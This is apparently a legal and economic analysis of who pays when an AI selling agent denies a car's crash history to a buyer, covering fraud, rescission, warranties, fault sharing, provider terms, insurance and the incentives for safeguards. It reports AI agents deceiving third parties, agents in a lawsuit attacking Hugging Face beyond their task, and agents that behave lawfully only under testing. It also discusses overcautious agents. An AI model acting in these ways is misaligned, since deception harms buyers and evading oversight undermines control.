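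The computer crime law also requires that a defendant acted *knowingly*, and AB 316 doesn't remove that requirement. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. These dates may help show that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were getting out of control. The complaint also points to reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as unethical and outside their task. That text is evidence of what the software processed, not of what anyone at OpenAI knew. If the court treats the agents' reasoning as the company's knowledge, future fraud claimants will cite the decision.

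The case can't settle much else for the car buyer. LASST is seeking court orders, not damages, so the court has no reason to consider the economic loss rule. LASST also hasn't claimed that the agents were defective products. OpenAI trained and ran them, so there is no separate deployer to share the blame, and no innocent user had asked for anything. A trial court's ruling also wouldn't bind other courts. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

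### How the deployer set up the agent

The app's operator turned a general model into a car-selling agent. In product liability terms, the model is a component and the agent is the finished product. A company that sells a finished product can be liable for defects in its components as well as in its own design. A component supplier is usually liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and the integration made the product defective.

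A company that supplies the underlying model can also face claims over the finished product. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims against Google to proceed partly because it had allegedly "substantially participated" in integrating its models into Character.AI, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google says the companies are entirely separate. A laboratory that sells the same model to thousands of customers is much less involved in the finished agent than one whose engineers helped write the app's sales instructions.

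The operator could easily have made the agent safer. It could have required the owner to approve any message about accidents or repairs. If that took her two minutes and prevented most of an expected $50 loss, it would easily pass Judge Hand's test. The operator could also have filled in the accident history automatically and run test sales. Herbosch counts better tools for human oversight among the possible alternative designs. A court could therefore find the agent defective because of how the operator configured it, even if the underlying model was reasonably safe.

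The economic loss rule would protect the operator from that product liability claim too, but the buyer could more easily avoid the rule by suing for negligent misrepresentation. Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people who carelessly give false information in the course of their business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, can be liable for the money that others lose by relying on it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case awarded damages for the same kind of wrong. The dealer fits this description closely, since the agent was answering a customer on its behalf about a car it was selling. If the dealer never read a sample of the messages or compared them with its repair records, the buyer could recover his $5,000 without proving that anyone knew about the lie.

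The app's operator is a less obvious defendant because it was not selling its own car, but it earned a commission and supplied the agent that wrote the messages. Some states would limit the claim further. Illinois, for example, generally makes an exception to its economic loss rule only for defendants in the business of supplying information for others to use in their transactions. The woman also had a financial interest in the sale, but the buyer would have to show that a reasonable private seller would have read the agent's messages.

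Herbosch would judge deployers by whether they chose a suitable agent, supervised it sensibly and had good reason to keep using it. They owe more care as they learn more about the agent's limits. An operator can't reasonably go on as before once the laboratory has clearly told it about false statements in negotiations. If the operator then trains the model further on its own most profitable sales, without removing those that depended on lies, it may have created the defect itself.

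## Recovering the money and dividing the loss

The buyer also has a contract with the woman who sold him the car, so he may be able to return the car for a refund, or keep it and claim $5,000, even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

### Returning the car

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, a chapter of an American business law textbook, explains that it can be fraudulent, negligent or innocent. All three kinds can entitle the buyer to *rescission*, which cancels the contract and makes each side give back what it received. Many American courts follow section 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which allows rescission even for an innocent misrepresentation if it was material and the buyer was justified in relying on it. The denial of the crash meets both conditions.

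Rescission can be worth far more than damages. In The In-House Lawyer's *The Court of Appeal clarifies the law on remedies for misrepresentation*, the lawyer Greg Standing describes an English dealer who sold Geoffrey Salt a "brand new" Cadillac for £21,895 in 2007. The car was two years old and had been in a collision. A county court judge thought it was too late to undo the sale and awarded Salt £3,000, the difference in value between a new car and the one he got. A second judge ordered the dealer to refund the whole price, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal agreed. The dealer had to prove that it deserved an allowance for the car's lost value and Salt's occasional use. Salt's delay did not count against him, because he learned the car's age only from documents the dealer disclosed during the lawsuit.

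*Rescission for Misrepresentation* (2016), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, welcomes the decision for confirming that rescission is the primary remedy for every kind of misrepresentation. Standing lists the usual reasons a buyer can still lose the right to rescind: the buyer accepted the contract after learning the truth, waited too long, can no longer return the car, or has sold it to an innocent third party. If the misrepresentation wasn't fraudulent, an English court may uphold the sale and award damages instead, under a provision of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 quoted in Clyde & Co's *Misrepresentation* (2015).

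In *Urquhart v Philbor Motors, Inc* (2004), a buyer alleged that a dealer's staff had knowingly misrepresented a vehicle's history. New York's Appellate Division held that he didn't need to prove financial loss to rescind for fraud. It also revived his claim under section 2-608 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American statute on sales of goods. That section lets a buyer return goods if a defect substantially reduces their value to him, whatever the seller knew.

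### Keeping the car and claiming damages

If the buyer wants to keep the car, his best claim against the woman is probably for breach of an *express warranty*. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's statement of fact about goods becomes a promise if it is part of the basis of the bargain. This rule covers private sellers as well as dealers, and it applies even if the seller believed the statement. Courts calculate the damages as they do for fraud, so he would get $5,000. Selling a car "as is" doesn't normally cancel a specific promise about its history. A signed contract that says it is the whole agreement may be a greater obstacle, especially against a dealer that uses printed forms.

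In England, the damages available depend on the speaker's state of mind, as Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors explain in *Chapter 9 key facts checklists*. But under section 2(1) of the 1967 act, the seller has to prove her innocence by showing that she believed, on reasonable grounds, that the facts were as stated. She knew about the crash, so she could hardly prove this if a court treated the agent's message as hers. *Armstrong v Strain* might protect her from a fraud claim, but she could still have to pay damages under this later statute. Coyle expects most misstatements by AI agents in Britain to count as negligent or innocent misrepresentation.

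The buyer is less likely to get his money back from his bank. American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic payments, but *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) reports that a payment usually counts as authorised if the consumer approved it himself, even if a scammer tricked him into doing so. British banks must reimburse many victims of such scams, but not people in ordinary disputes with sellers who did not intend to defraud them. The buyer would therefore again have to find a human who intended to defraud him.

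### Attributing the agent's messages to the seller

The woman might argue that she never agreed to this sale because she never read the messages. Two American statutes make that argument very weak. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts General Court's version, an electronic agent can make a contract with an individual. Two electronic agents can also make a contract with each other, even if no human knew what they were doing.

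UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the official comments includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) provides only that a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It doesn't define when an action is attributable, which leaves that question to other law.

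These statutes bind the woman to the contract, but neither attributes the software's knowledge to her, so they help the buyer with rescission and warranty claims much more than with fraud. Jaupi quotes Chanté Eliaszadeh, a lawyer who specialises in AI and blockchains, as saying that users are usually the starting point for responsibility and that liability "will usually follow control". That fairly describes liability in contract, but control over the software doesn't establish the scienter that fraud requires.

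Her lawyer could also argue that the lie came from the resale app, an outsider to the contract. Section 164 protects a party who gives value in good faith, without reason to know that someone else has misled the other side. But courts don't normally treat a negotiator as an outsider, and it would be strange to let the woman keep the price she got through the messages while denying responsibility for them.

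### Learning of the lie and keeping the money

Suppose the buyer discovers the crash a week later and sends her copies of the messages. If she replies that the sale is final and keeps the money, she may have ratified what the agent did by accepting its benefits. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, this counts as ratification only if she knows the material facts at the time. She must also accept or reject the whole transaction, so she can't approve the price and reject the lie.

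If a human broker had lied, ratification would make her liable for his fraud as though she had authorised it. Software can't commit fraud, so there may be no fraud for her to ratify, but a court might still hold that she had adopted the false statement. That would hardly affect the $5,000, which she probably owed under the warranty anyway, but she would look much less innocent if the buyer also asked for punitive damages.

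The buyer can also claim *restitution*, which requires people to give up gains they have no right to keep, even if they did nothing wrong. Here the gains are the woman's $4,750 and the app's $250. An innocent person may have a defence if she has spent the money on something she wouldn't otherwise have bought. The defence doesn't cover money she spends after she learns the truth.

### The two remedies in the car sale

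| Result | Buyer has | Woman has | Resale app has |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Car worth $9,000 | $13,300 | $700 |
| Rescission; app keeps its commission | $14,000 | Car worth $9,000 and a $700 shortfall | $700 |
| Rescission; app refunds its commission | $14,000 | Car worth $9,000 | Nothing |
| Damages of $5,000 from the woman | Car worth $9,000 and $5,000 | $8,300 | $700 |
| Damages; app refunds the extra $250 | Car worth $9,000 and $5,000 | $8,550 | $450 |

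Under rescission, the woman must return $14,000 although she received only $13,300. Whether she can recover the $700 difference from the app depends first on its terms. If the terms don't cover this, she can argue that a broker doesn't earn a commission on a sale undone by its own false statement.

The buyer's choice may depend on what has happened to the car. If its value has fallen from $9,000 to $8,000 by the time he discovers the crash, rescission still gives him $14,000, less any allowance the woman can prove for his use of it. Damages would give him $5,000 and leave him to bear the $1,000 fall in value. He would prefer damages if he likes the car or has already repaired it. In the business variant there is no commission to dispute, so the dealer either refunds $14,000 and takes the car back or pays $5,000.

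### Dividing a judgment among several defendants

The buyer may also sue the companies for negligence, particularly if the woman has spent the money. Suppose he overcomes the economic loss rule and a court finds that all three defendants were careless. Under *comparative fault*, the court divides the $5,000 loss among them by percentage, for example 10% ($500) to the woman for not reading the messages, 60% ($3,000) to the app's operator for giving the agent no limits, and 30% ($1,500) to the laboratory for releasing a model that deceives people in negotiations. If the court found the buyer careless too, it could reduce his award, though courts generally don't do this for the benefit of someone who defrauded him.

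Now suppose the app's operator is bankrupt and pays nothing. What the buyer receives depends on the state.

| Rule | Woman pays | Laboratory pays | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share (several liability) | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Buyer may collect everything from any defendant (joint and several liability), and chooses the laboratory | Nothing at first | $5,000 at first | $5,000 |
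| Solvent defendants divide the missing share in proportion to their fault | $1,250 | $3,750 | $5,000 |

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence. California has kept it for economic losses such as this one. In Texas, it generally applies only to a defendant who is more than 50% responsible. Here only the bankrupt operator meets that threshold, so the buyer would get $2,000. English law makes each defendant liable for the full amount.

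A defendant who pays more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. If the laboratory pays $5,000, it can claim at least $500 from the woman, or $1,250 if she must help cover the operator's share. The buyer could instead collect all $5,000 from the woman, who may be the easiest defendant to find. She would then have to sue the laboratory, which might cost her more than she recovered. Many states don't allow contribution claims by people who caused the loss intentionally.

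*Indemnity* moves the whole loss from one party to another. It can arise from a contract, or from a rule that lets someone who is liable only because of another's fault recover from that person. The woman might claim indemnity from the operator if she had to pay under the warranty. But full indemnity would leave her with the entire $13,300, which is $4,750 more than an honest sale would have brought.

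Dividing the loss purely by fault has a similar flaw. If everyone were solvent and the woman paid her 10% share, she would keep $12,800, which is $4,250 more than from an honest sale, and the companies would in effect be paying her for the lie. A court should therefore order those who gained from the lie to return their gains before dividing the remaining loss by fault. If the woman returned her $4,750 gain but the operator was bankrupt, only $250 would be left to divide. Percentages of fault matter much more when she has spent the money and can't repay it.

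### What providers' terms say

Contracts between the defendants can change who ultimately pays. If the woman had used an AI lab's own agent instead of the resale app, she would have accepted terms like those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions that "dots", the company's personal agents, take and the content they share. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes "reviewing actions and communications". The woman read none of her agent's messages, so OpenAI could argue that she had broken this term. The company's general limits on liability are in its *Terms of Use* (2026). Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and forbid them to use the service to deceive anyone.

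| Term for American consumers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent's actions | The user | The user |
| Most the company will pay the user | The fees paid for the service in 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | The fees paid in six months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses and organisations | All users, including individuals |

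A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. As worded, Anthropic's indemnity clause could also make a private seller reimburse the company if the car buyer sued Anthropic and won. A court might read that clause narrowly, since judges are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's negligence unless the wording is very clear.

Other providers take a similar approach. Loyal Agents examined four consumer AI products and found that all four implicitly placed risk on users, including in their paid versions. Jaupi notes that the terms for Coinbase's AgentKit, a toolkit for agents that hold cryptocurrency, state that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view and found new concerns about responsibility and liability. Earlier research found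 that people don't understand such terms well.

These terms don't bind the buyer if he never agreed to them. The woman and a provider can agree that she will bear a loss, but their agreement can't take away his right to sue either of them. He should still check whether he accepted any terms himself. If he opened an account with the resale app to message the seller, he may have agreed to a liability cap or arbitration.

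Consumer law can also override the terms in the woman's favour. California law governs OpenAI's American terms, and a California statute prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud. European consumers have more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the $100 cap and the indemnity only to business use, and promise consumers reasonable skill and care. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland don't limit liability for fraud or where a limit would be unlawful. In Britain, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. The statutory remedies for a badly performed service include repeating it or reducing its price, but Coyle considers these often inadequate for expensive or irreversible transactions. A full price reduction would return only the woman's $700 commission. None of these protections reduces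 what she owes the buyer.

The app's operator has a separate contract with the laboratory. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends its business customers only against intellectual property claims. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims about their data or about uses that break its policies, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement is broader and requires customers to indemnify the company for claims related to their own applications. Under a clause like that, the resale app's operator would have to reimburse the laboratory's $1,500 share and would bear $4,500 in total. If the operator is bankrupt, the laboratory would recover little of its share.

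Both agreements generally cap liability at 12 months' fees but exempt indemnities from the cap. Suppose the operator pays the laboratory $40,000 a year, and the agent deceives 100 buyers who lose $500,000 in total. The laboratory's 30% share would be $150,000, but the cap could limit the operator's claim against the laboratory to $40,000. The cap would not apply to the operator's promise to indemnify the laboratory.

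### Insurance

The woman's home insurance is unlikely to help, because such policies usually cover liability for injuries and damaged property, and the buyer has suffered neither. A business's general liability policy has much the same limit. The dealer and the app's operator would need *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in a business's services.

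These policies usually exclude fraud and other dishonest acts. A California statute also bars insurers from covering losses that the insured causes wilfully, though it preserves cover for negligence. When someone other than the insured acted deliberately, courts often consider the event from the insured's point of view. In *Liberty Surplus v Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee had sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working, and the student sued the company for negligently hiring and supervising the employee. The California Supreme Court held that the harm could be an accident from the company's point of view, even though the employee had acted deliberately. A dealer that carelessly used a deceptive AI agent could make the same argument, and in its case no human intended any harm.

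The dealer could still lose its insurance cover, depending on how the exclusion is worded. If the policy excludes dishonest acts "by the insured", an honest dealer should still be covered. If it excludes any claim arising from a dishonest act, the insurer could argue that the agent's lie was such an act. The dealer would reply that software can't be dishonest, which is also its defence to the buyer's fraud claim.

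Even an innocent dealer's insurance may cover one remedy and not another. California courts don't allow people to insure against having to return money they wrongly obtained, so an insurer might refuse to pay for a $14,000 refund. Many policies also exclude liability for promises made in contracts, so the warranty claim might not be covered. The policy is most likely to cover the buyer's claim for negligent misrepresentation.

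Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for errors and omissions policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A dealer with that exclusion would have no cover for its agent's false statements, however careful the dealer had been.

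Part of the difficulty with insurance is setting a price. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, writes that agents leave thin audit trails and don't behave the same way each time. An insurer also needs to know which claims can succeed before it can estimate their cost. It isn't settled that an agent's fraud is attributable to its owner, although Li treats this as settled for agents' actions in general.

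New insurance products cover some of the risk. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not cover losses from a selling agent that has always lied in one sale out of 100, because its performance hasn't become worse.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two start-ups. An agent's provider would leave its fee in escrow until the task was complete, and would post collateral before handling a user's money. For a premium, an underwriter could also promise to reimburse the user if the agent failed. The researchers accept that pricing this risk accurately will be the main obstacle. Their standard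 protects the agent's user, so it would need to change to help the car buyer. For example, the app could hold his $14,000 until a mechanic had inspected the car.

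## What each allocation rewards: incentives to build agents that refuse

The rules on who pays for a lie also affect how often agents lie. A company has much more reason to build an honest agent if it has to compensate deceived buyers. An honest agent would still help the woman selling her car. Her request is lawful, and the agent should carry it out without deceiving anyone.

### Refusing a method instead of a request

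AI developers train their models to turn down harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. This teaches a model to recognise bad requests, but a request to sell a car this week for as much as possible is innocent. The agent comes up with the dishonest idea later, when a buyer asks about accidents and a truthful answer would lower the price. It then has to reject its own plan and find another way to reach the user's goal.

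Telling the buyer about the crash isn't always best, because the repair invoice is in the woman's private email and she may want to decide how to disclose it. Asking her first is safer, but she may take hours to reply and the buyer may lose interest. The agent could also refer the buyer to her for questions about the car's history.

A company could therefore test its model on thousands of harmful requests, get a perfect score, and still release the agent that denied the crash. A better test would make an ordinary request, put an awkward fact in the agent's files and give the agent a reason to hide it. A model that refuses some requests can still choose dishonest methods. In the fraud simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused to rewrite the board minutes in a run where it had already misled an investor.

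According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company replaced the refusal style in its rules with *safe completion*, where a model gives whatever help it safely can instead of just declining. This approach focuses more on the response than on the request, so it suits a case in which the user did nothing wrong. But OpenAI developed it mainly for questions whose answers people could misuse, not for agents that bargain with strangers.

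### Developers' rules on deceiving other people

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) prohibited high-risk activities, including deception and hacking, unless an agent's instructions explicitly authorised them. The woman authorised only a sale, so denying the crash would have broken this rule. Users couldn't authorise illegal deception, because they couldn't override a separate rule that required models to operate within the law.

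One example in that edition resembles the car sale. A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The recommended response is to decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal or how to approach the hospital's billing department. The right response is the same in the car sale, even though the agent came up with the dishonest method itself.

OpenAI also told its models not to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. An agent following both rules would refuse to lie for the woman but wouldn't contact the buyer without her knowledge. That is probably a sensible limit for software that reads people's email, although the buyer would prefer a warning.

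OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is minimising harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The car sale is one such situation because the woman gave no instructions about honesty.

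Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in most respects. But OpenAI has made the principle on controlling side effects a user-level rule, so users can now explicitly override it, which nobody could do before. Under the new edition, a model also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. That would cover an agent that paid a freelancer to produce the false service record.

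In its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Among the standards of a good professional, it lists not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. The agent in the car sale deceived a third party in this way. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's reason for caring so much about honesty, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential.

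These documents don't replace legal duties, because a company can rewrite its own rules and the car buyer can't sue merely because a model broke them. An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" gives a corporate product the authority of public law.

Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully reflect its specification, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how closely they follow it. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival quote a few months after Anthropic published its constitution. Making a model follow a rule against deception takes money and effort, and liability affects whether a company thinks the expense is worthwhile.

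### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require companies to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help the user. An agent would be loyal to its user, but only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each legal rule into computer code, as earlier scholars often assumed they would, because AI models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. A future agent could look up the law that applies, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

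They present their proposal as a complement to making users or companies liable, especially where liability is a weak safeguard. Their main example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They worry most about settings with much higher stakes than a used-car sale, but they want agents to obey core parts of criminal law, which would include the law against fraud. Liability is also weak in the car sale if all the people involved were honest.

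Fraud requires a guilty mind, which software arguably lacks, so an agent told only to obey the law might be able to deceive people without breaking that instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the danger as conduct that would be illegal if a human did it, which offers a way around this problem. The agent would have to check whether a human who had read the invoice could lawfully send the same message. A simpler instruction, never to state as fact anything that the agent's records contradict, might work better.

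Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents but doubts that developers can reliably make agents follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents won't follow the law by default. Hernandez Delgado worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to behave lawfully during tests and behaves differently once oversight weakens.

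Another objection is that an agent can follow the letter of the law while violating its spirit. An agent trained only to avoid false statements might send photographs that hide the repaired side of the car and truthfully say that the pictures show no damage. To avoid this, the agent would have to understand why the law prohibits fraud and apply that purpose to new tricks. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the difficulty of teaching AI systems human values, which following the law was supposed to avoid. The objection is weaker for fraud than for vaguer laws, because a company can at least test whether buyers are misled about a known fact.

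Hernandez Delgado would add a benchmark for legal compliance, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-concept, and monitoring after release, all of which cost money.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose an agent performs 1,000,000 tasks a year for many users. Most aren't sales, and the agent commits fraud in only 100 of them, each time costing a buyer $5,000. A safeguard that compares messages with the agent's records would stop 90% of these frauds. The developer or deployer that could install it (the *builder*) would pay $100,000 a year for it and lose another $40,000 because it would wrongly block some honest tasks.

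| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 10 |
| Buyers' losses | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost to the builder | Nothing | $140,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $190,000 |

The safeguard costs $140,000 and prevents $450,000 of losses, so it is worth building. An economist might leave out the money that buyers lose, because the sellers gain it, and count only the costs that benefit nobody, such as extra inspections and the sales honest sellers lose when buyers stop trusting them. By that measure, the safeguard would still be worth building if each dollar of fraud caused at least 31 cents of such costs.

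Whether the builder installs the safeguard depends on *s*, the share of the buyers' loss it has to pay. Under strict liability, the builder pays $500,000 × *s* without the safeguard. With it, the builder pays $140,000 plus $50,000 × *s* for the ten frauds that remain. The safeguard is cheaper if *s* is greater than 140/450, or about 31%.

Under a negligence rule that requires the safeguard, a builder that installs it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining frauds. It therefore installs the safeguard if $500,000 × *s* is greater than $140,000, which is true when *s* is above 28%.

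| Share of losses the builder pays | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with it, strict liability | Cost with it, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100,000 | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $155,000 | $140,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $165,000 | $140,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $190,000 | $140,000 |

The 28% figure assumes that a careless builder pays all 100 buyers, although ten would have lost money even with the safeguard. That assumption is plausible, because each buyer can show a 90% chance that the safeguard would have protected him. If courts instead gave each buyer 90% of his loss, the threshold would again be 31%.

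Strict liability also gives the builder a reason to look for better safeguards, an advantage these thresholds don't show. A strictly liable builder that pays for every loss still owes $50,000 a year after installing the safeguard, so it would pay up to that amount for a way to stop the remaining ten frauds. Under negligence, the builder has no financial reason to look for such a method until a court might require one.

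### Undetected fraud, caps and builders that cannot pay

Many buyers never find out they were deceived. If 40 of the 100 buyers discover the truth and half of those recover their money, the builder pays only 20% of the losses. Under either rule, it would then save money by leaving out the safeguard.

Higher damages can correct for this. In a 1998 article, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that courts should multiply damages by one divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. With a 20% chance, each successful buyer would get five times his loss, or $25,000. Double damages would be enough in this example, because under strict liability the builder's costs would be $200,000 without the safeguard and $160,000 with it. But the law often reserves multiplied damages for deliberate wrongs. The Massachusetts consumer statute, for instance, allows double or triple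 damages mainly for wilful or knowing violations, so a builder that never checked its agent's messages might escape them.

A cap on liability can remove the builder's incentive to install the safeguard. Suppose the 100 buyers recover everything from the users, but the builder's terms of service let each user recover only $100 from the builder. The builder would pay $10,000, or 2% of the losses. A cap on the builder's total liability would also remove the incentive if it were below $190,000 under strict liability, or $140,000 under negligence. Multiplying damages wouldn't help if the same cap applied to the multiplied amount.

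Bankruptcy works like a cap. In a 1986 article, Shavell analysed *judgment-proof* defendants, people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause. They take too little care because they ignore any loss greater than what they own. For example, a start-up with $170,000 that faces claims for all of the losses would lose everything under strict liability, with or without the safeguard. If it spent $140,000 on the safeguard, it would lose its remaining $30,000 to the ten buyers who were still deceived, so it would gain nothing from being careful. Under negligence, it could install the safeguard and keep the $30,000. Shavell showed that negligence can therefore make defendants take care even when they are too poor for strict liability to influence.

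Lawmakers could require builders to carry insurance. That helps if the insurer can check for the safeguard and charge less for agents that have it. If the insurer can't tell the difference, insurance may weaken the incentive further, because a careless builder pays the same premium as a careful one.

Hernandez Delgado suggests treating an AI agent a little like a Spanish investment fund, which can hold its own assets and be sued or fined even though it isn't a legal person. Claimants would then have a known source of money. But if the people behind the agent weren't also liable, a $100,000 fund would affect them much as a $100,000 cap on their liability would.

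### The six allocations compared

| Who pays | Who can act on the incentive | Pressure to refuse too much | Reward for not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | The user, who can choose an agent and read its messages | Low | High for the builder, which doesn't pay |
| Deployer, vicariously | The deployer, which controls instructions, tools and approvals | Moderate | Considerable, because monitoring produces evidence |
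| Developer, strictly | The developer, which trains and tests the model | High if users bear the cost of blocked tasks | Considerable, for the same reason |
| Developer, for negligence | The developer, up to the standard courts set | Moderate, and higher if the standard is unclear | Low if courts expect thorough testing |
| Only people with intent | Dishonest users and employees | Very low | Very high |
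| Company without a compliance defence | The company and whoever writes the standard | Depends on the standard | Low for what the standard covers, high for the rest |

Making the user alone pay would probably do little to reward safer agents. The average fraud loss is 50 cents per task, and the safeguard costs 14 cents. Users who had to compensate buyers would have reason to pay 14 cents more for an agent that saved them 45, but few would notice such small amounts, and an ordinary user can't tell from an app store description which agent lies less.

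Users may also prefer the dishonest agent, even if they don't know why it does better. The woman gained $4,750 from the lie. If one in five deceived buyers recovers $5,000 from the seller, she pays $1,000 on average and keeps $3,750. She would be better off with an honest agent only if the chance of repaying the buyer were above 95%. If sellers rated two resale apps by the prices they achieved, the app with the dishonest agent could get the higher rating.

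The incentive is worse for a business that runs its own agent. The dealer gains the full $5,000 from each lie, so even certain repayment would only cancel its gain. If a large chain of dealers ran the agent and it committed 100 frauds a year, the safeguard would cost the chain $140,000 plus $450,000 in lost dishonest gains. The chain would install it only if it expected to pay at least 131% of buyers' losses under strict liability, or 118% under negligence. A business that cares about its reputation may behave better than this, but ordinary compensation alone can't make honesty profitable, which is a good reason to add fines or multiplied damages.

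The resale app gains much less. At a 5% commission, it would lose $250 for each lie the safeguard prevented, or $22,500 for 90 lies. Its threshold under strict liability would rise from 31% to about 36%.

The app's operator is therefore a reasonable target for vicarious liability, but its liability may still be too small to justify building its own safeguard. Suppose ten apps use the same model and share the million tasks equally. Each has ten frauds a year, costing buyers a total of $50,000, so the safeguard would save each operator at most $45,000. If a safeguard cost $100,000 to build, no operator would build its own, but the developer could build one for all ten apps.

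Making the developer liable gives the incentive to the company that can make the model more honest. The operators could achieve the same result by contract if each paid the developer $14,000 a year to do so. But they would need a way to check that the model was more honest, and the developer would have less reason to offer the improvement if its contracts already required the operators to reimburse its losses.

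### Agents that refuse too much

A company that pays for fraud but not for lost opportunities may build an agent that is too cautious. For example, a second safeguard might stop nine of the remaining ten frauds, preventing $45,000 in losses, but block honest tasks worth $200,000. Suppose the builder is strictly liable for every fraud loss but loses only $30,000 in fees from the blocked tasks, while users bear the other $170,000. The builder would install the safeguard because it would save $15,000, even though everyone together would be $155,000 worse off.

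An overcautious selling agent might refuse to sell any car with a repair history, which would mostly hurt honest owners of repaired cars. If damages were multiplied by more than is needed to make up for fraud that goes undetected, agents would become even more cautious.

A negligence rule should lead agents to block fewer legitimate tasks, because a builder doesn't have to go beyond reasonable care. But if nobody knows what courts will require, some builders will take more precautions than they need to. Courts could reduce this problem by considering the legitimate tasks a safeguard blocks when they decide whether it was reasonable.

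Constant requests for approval are another form of overcaution. OpenAI warned in its 2025 specification that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. A deployer might still want such requests, because an approval makes the user look responsible for what the agent did. If the woman had to approve 60 messages to sell one car, she might well approve the denial of the crash without reading it. A single request that quoted the invoice beside the proposed message would protect the buyer much better.

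### Rewards for not knowing

Strict liability can also discourage a company from looking for fraud. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, explained in a 1994 article on corporate crime that monitoring employees prevents some crimes but makes the authorities more likely to discover the others. If the second effect is large enough, monitoring increases the company's expected penalties.

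The same can happen with an AI agent. Without monitoring, the builder in the example pays for 20% of 100 frauds, or $100,000. Suppose it starts reviewing the agent's messages and prevents 40 frauds, but its records help more of the remaining victims prove their claims, so it now pays half of their losses. It would owe $150,000 for the other 60 frauds, plus the cost of the review. Monitoring would leave the builder financially worse off, even though it would reduce buyers' losses before compensation by $200,000.

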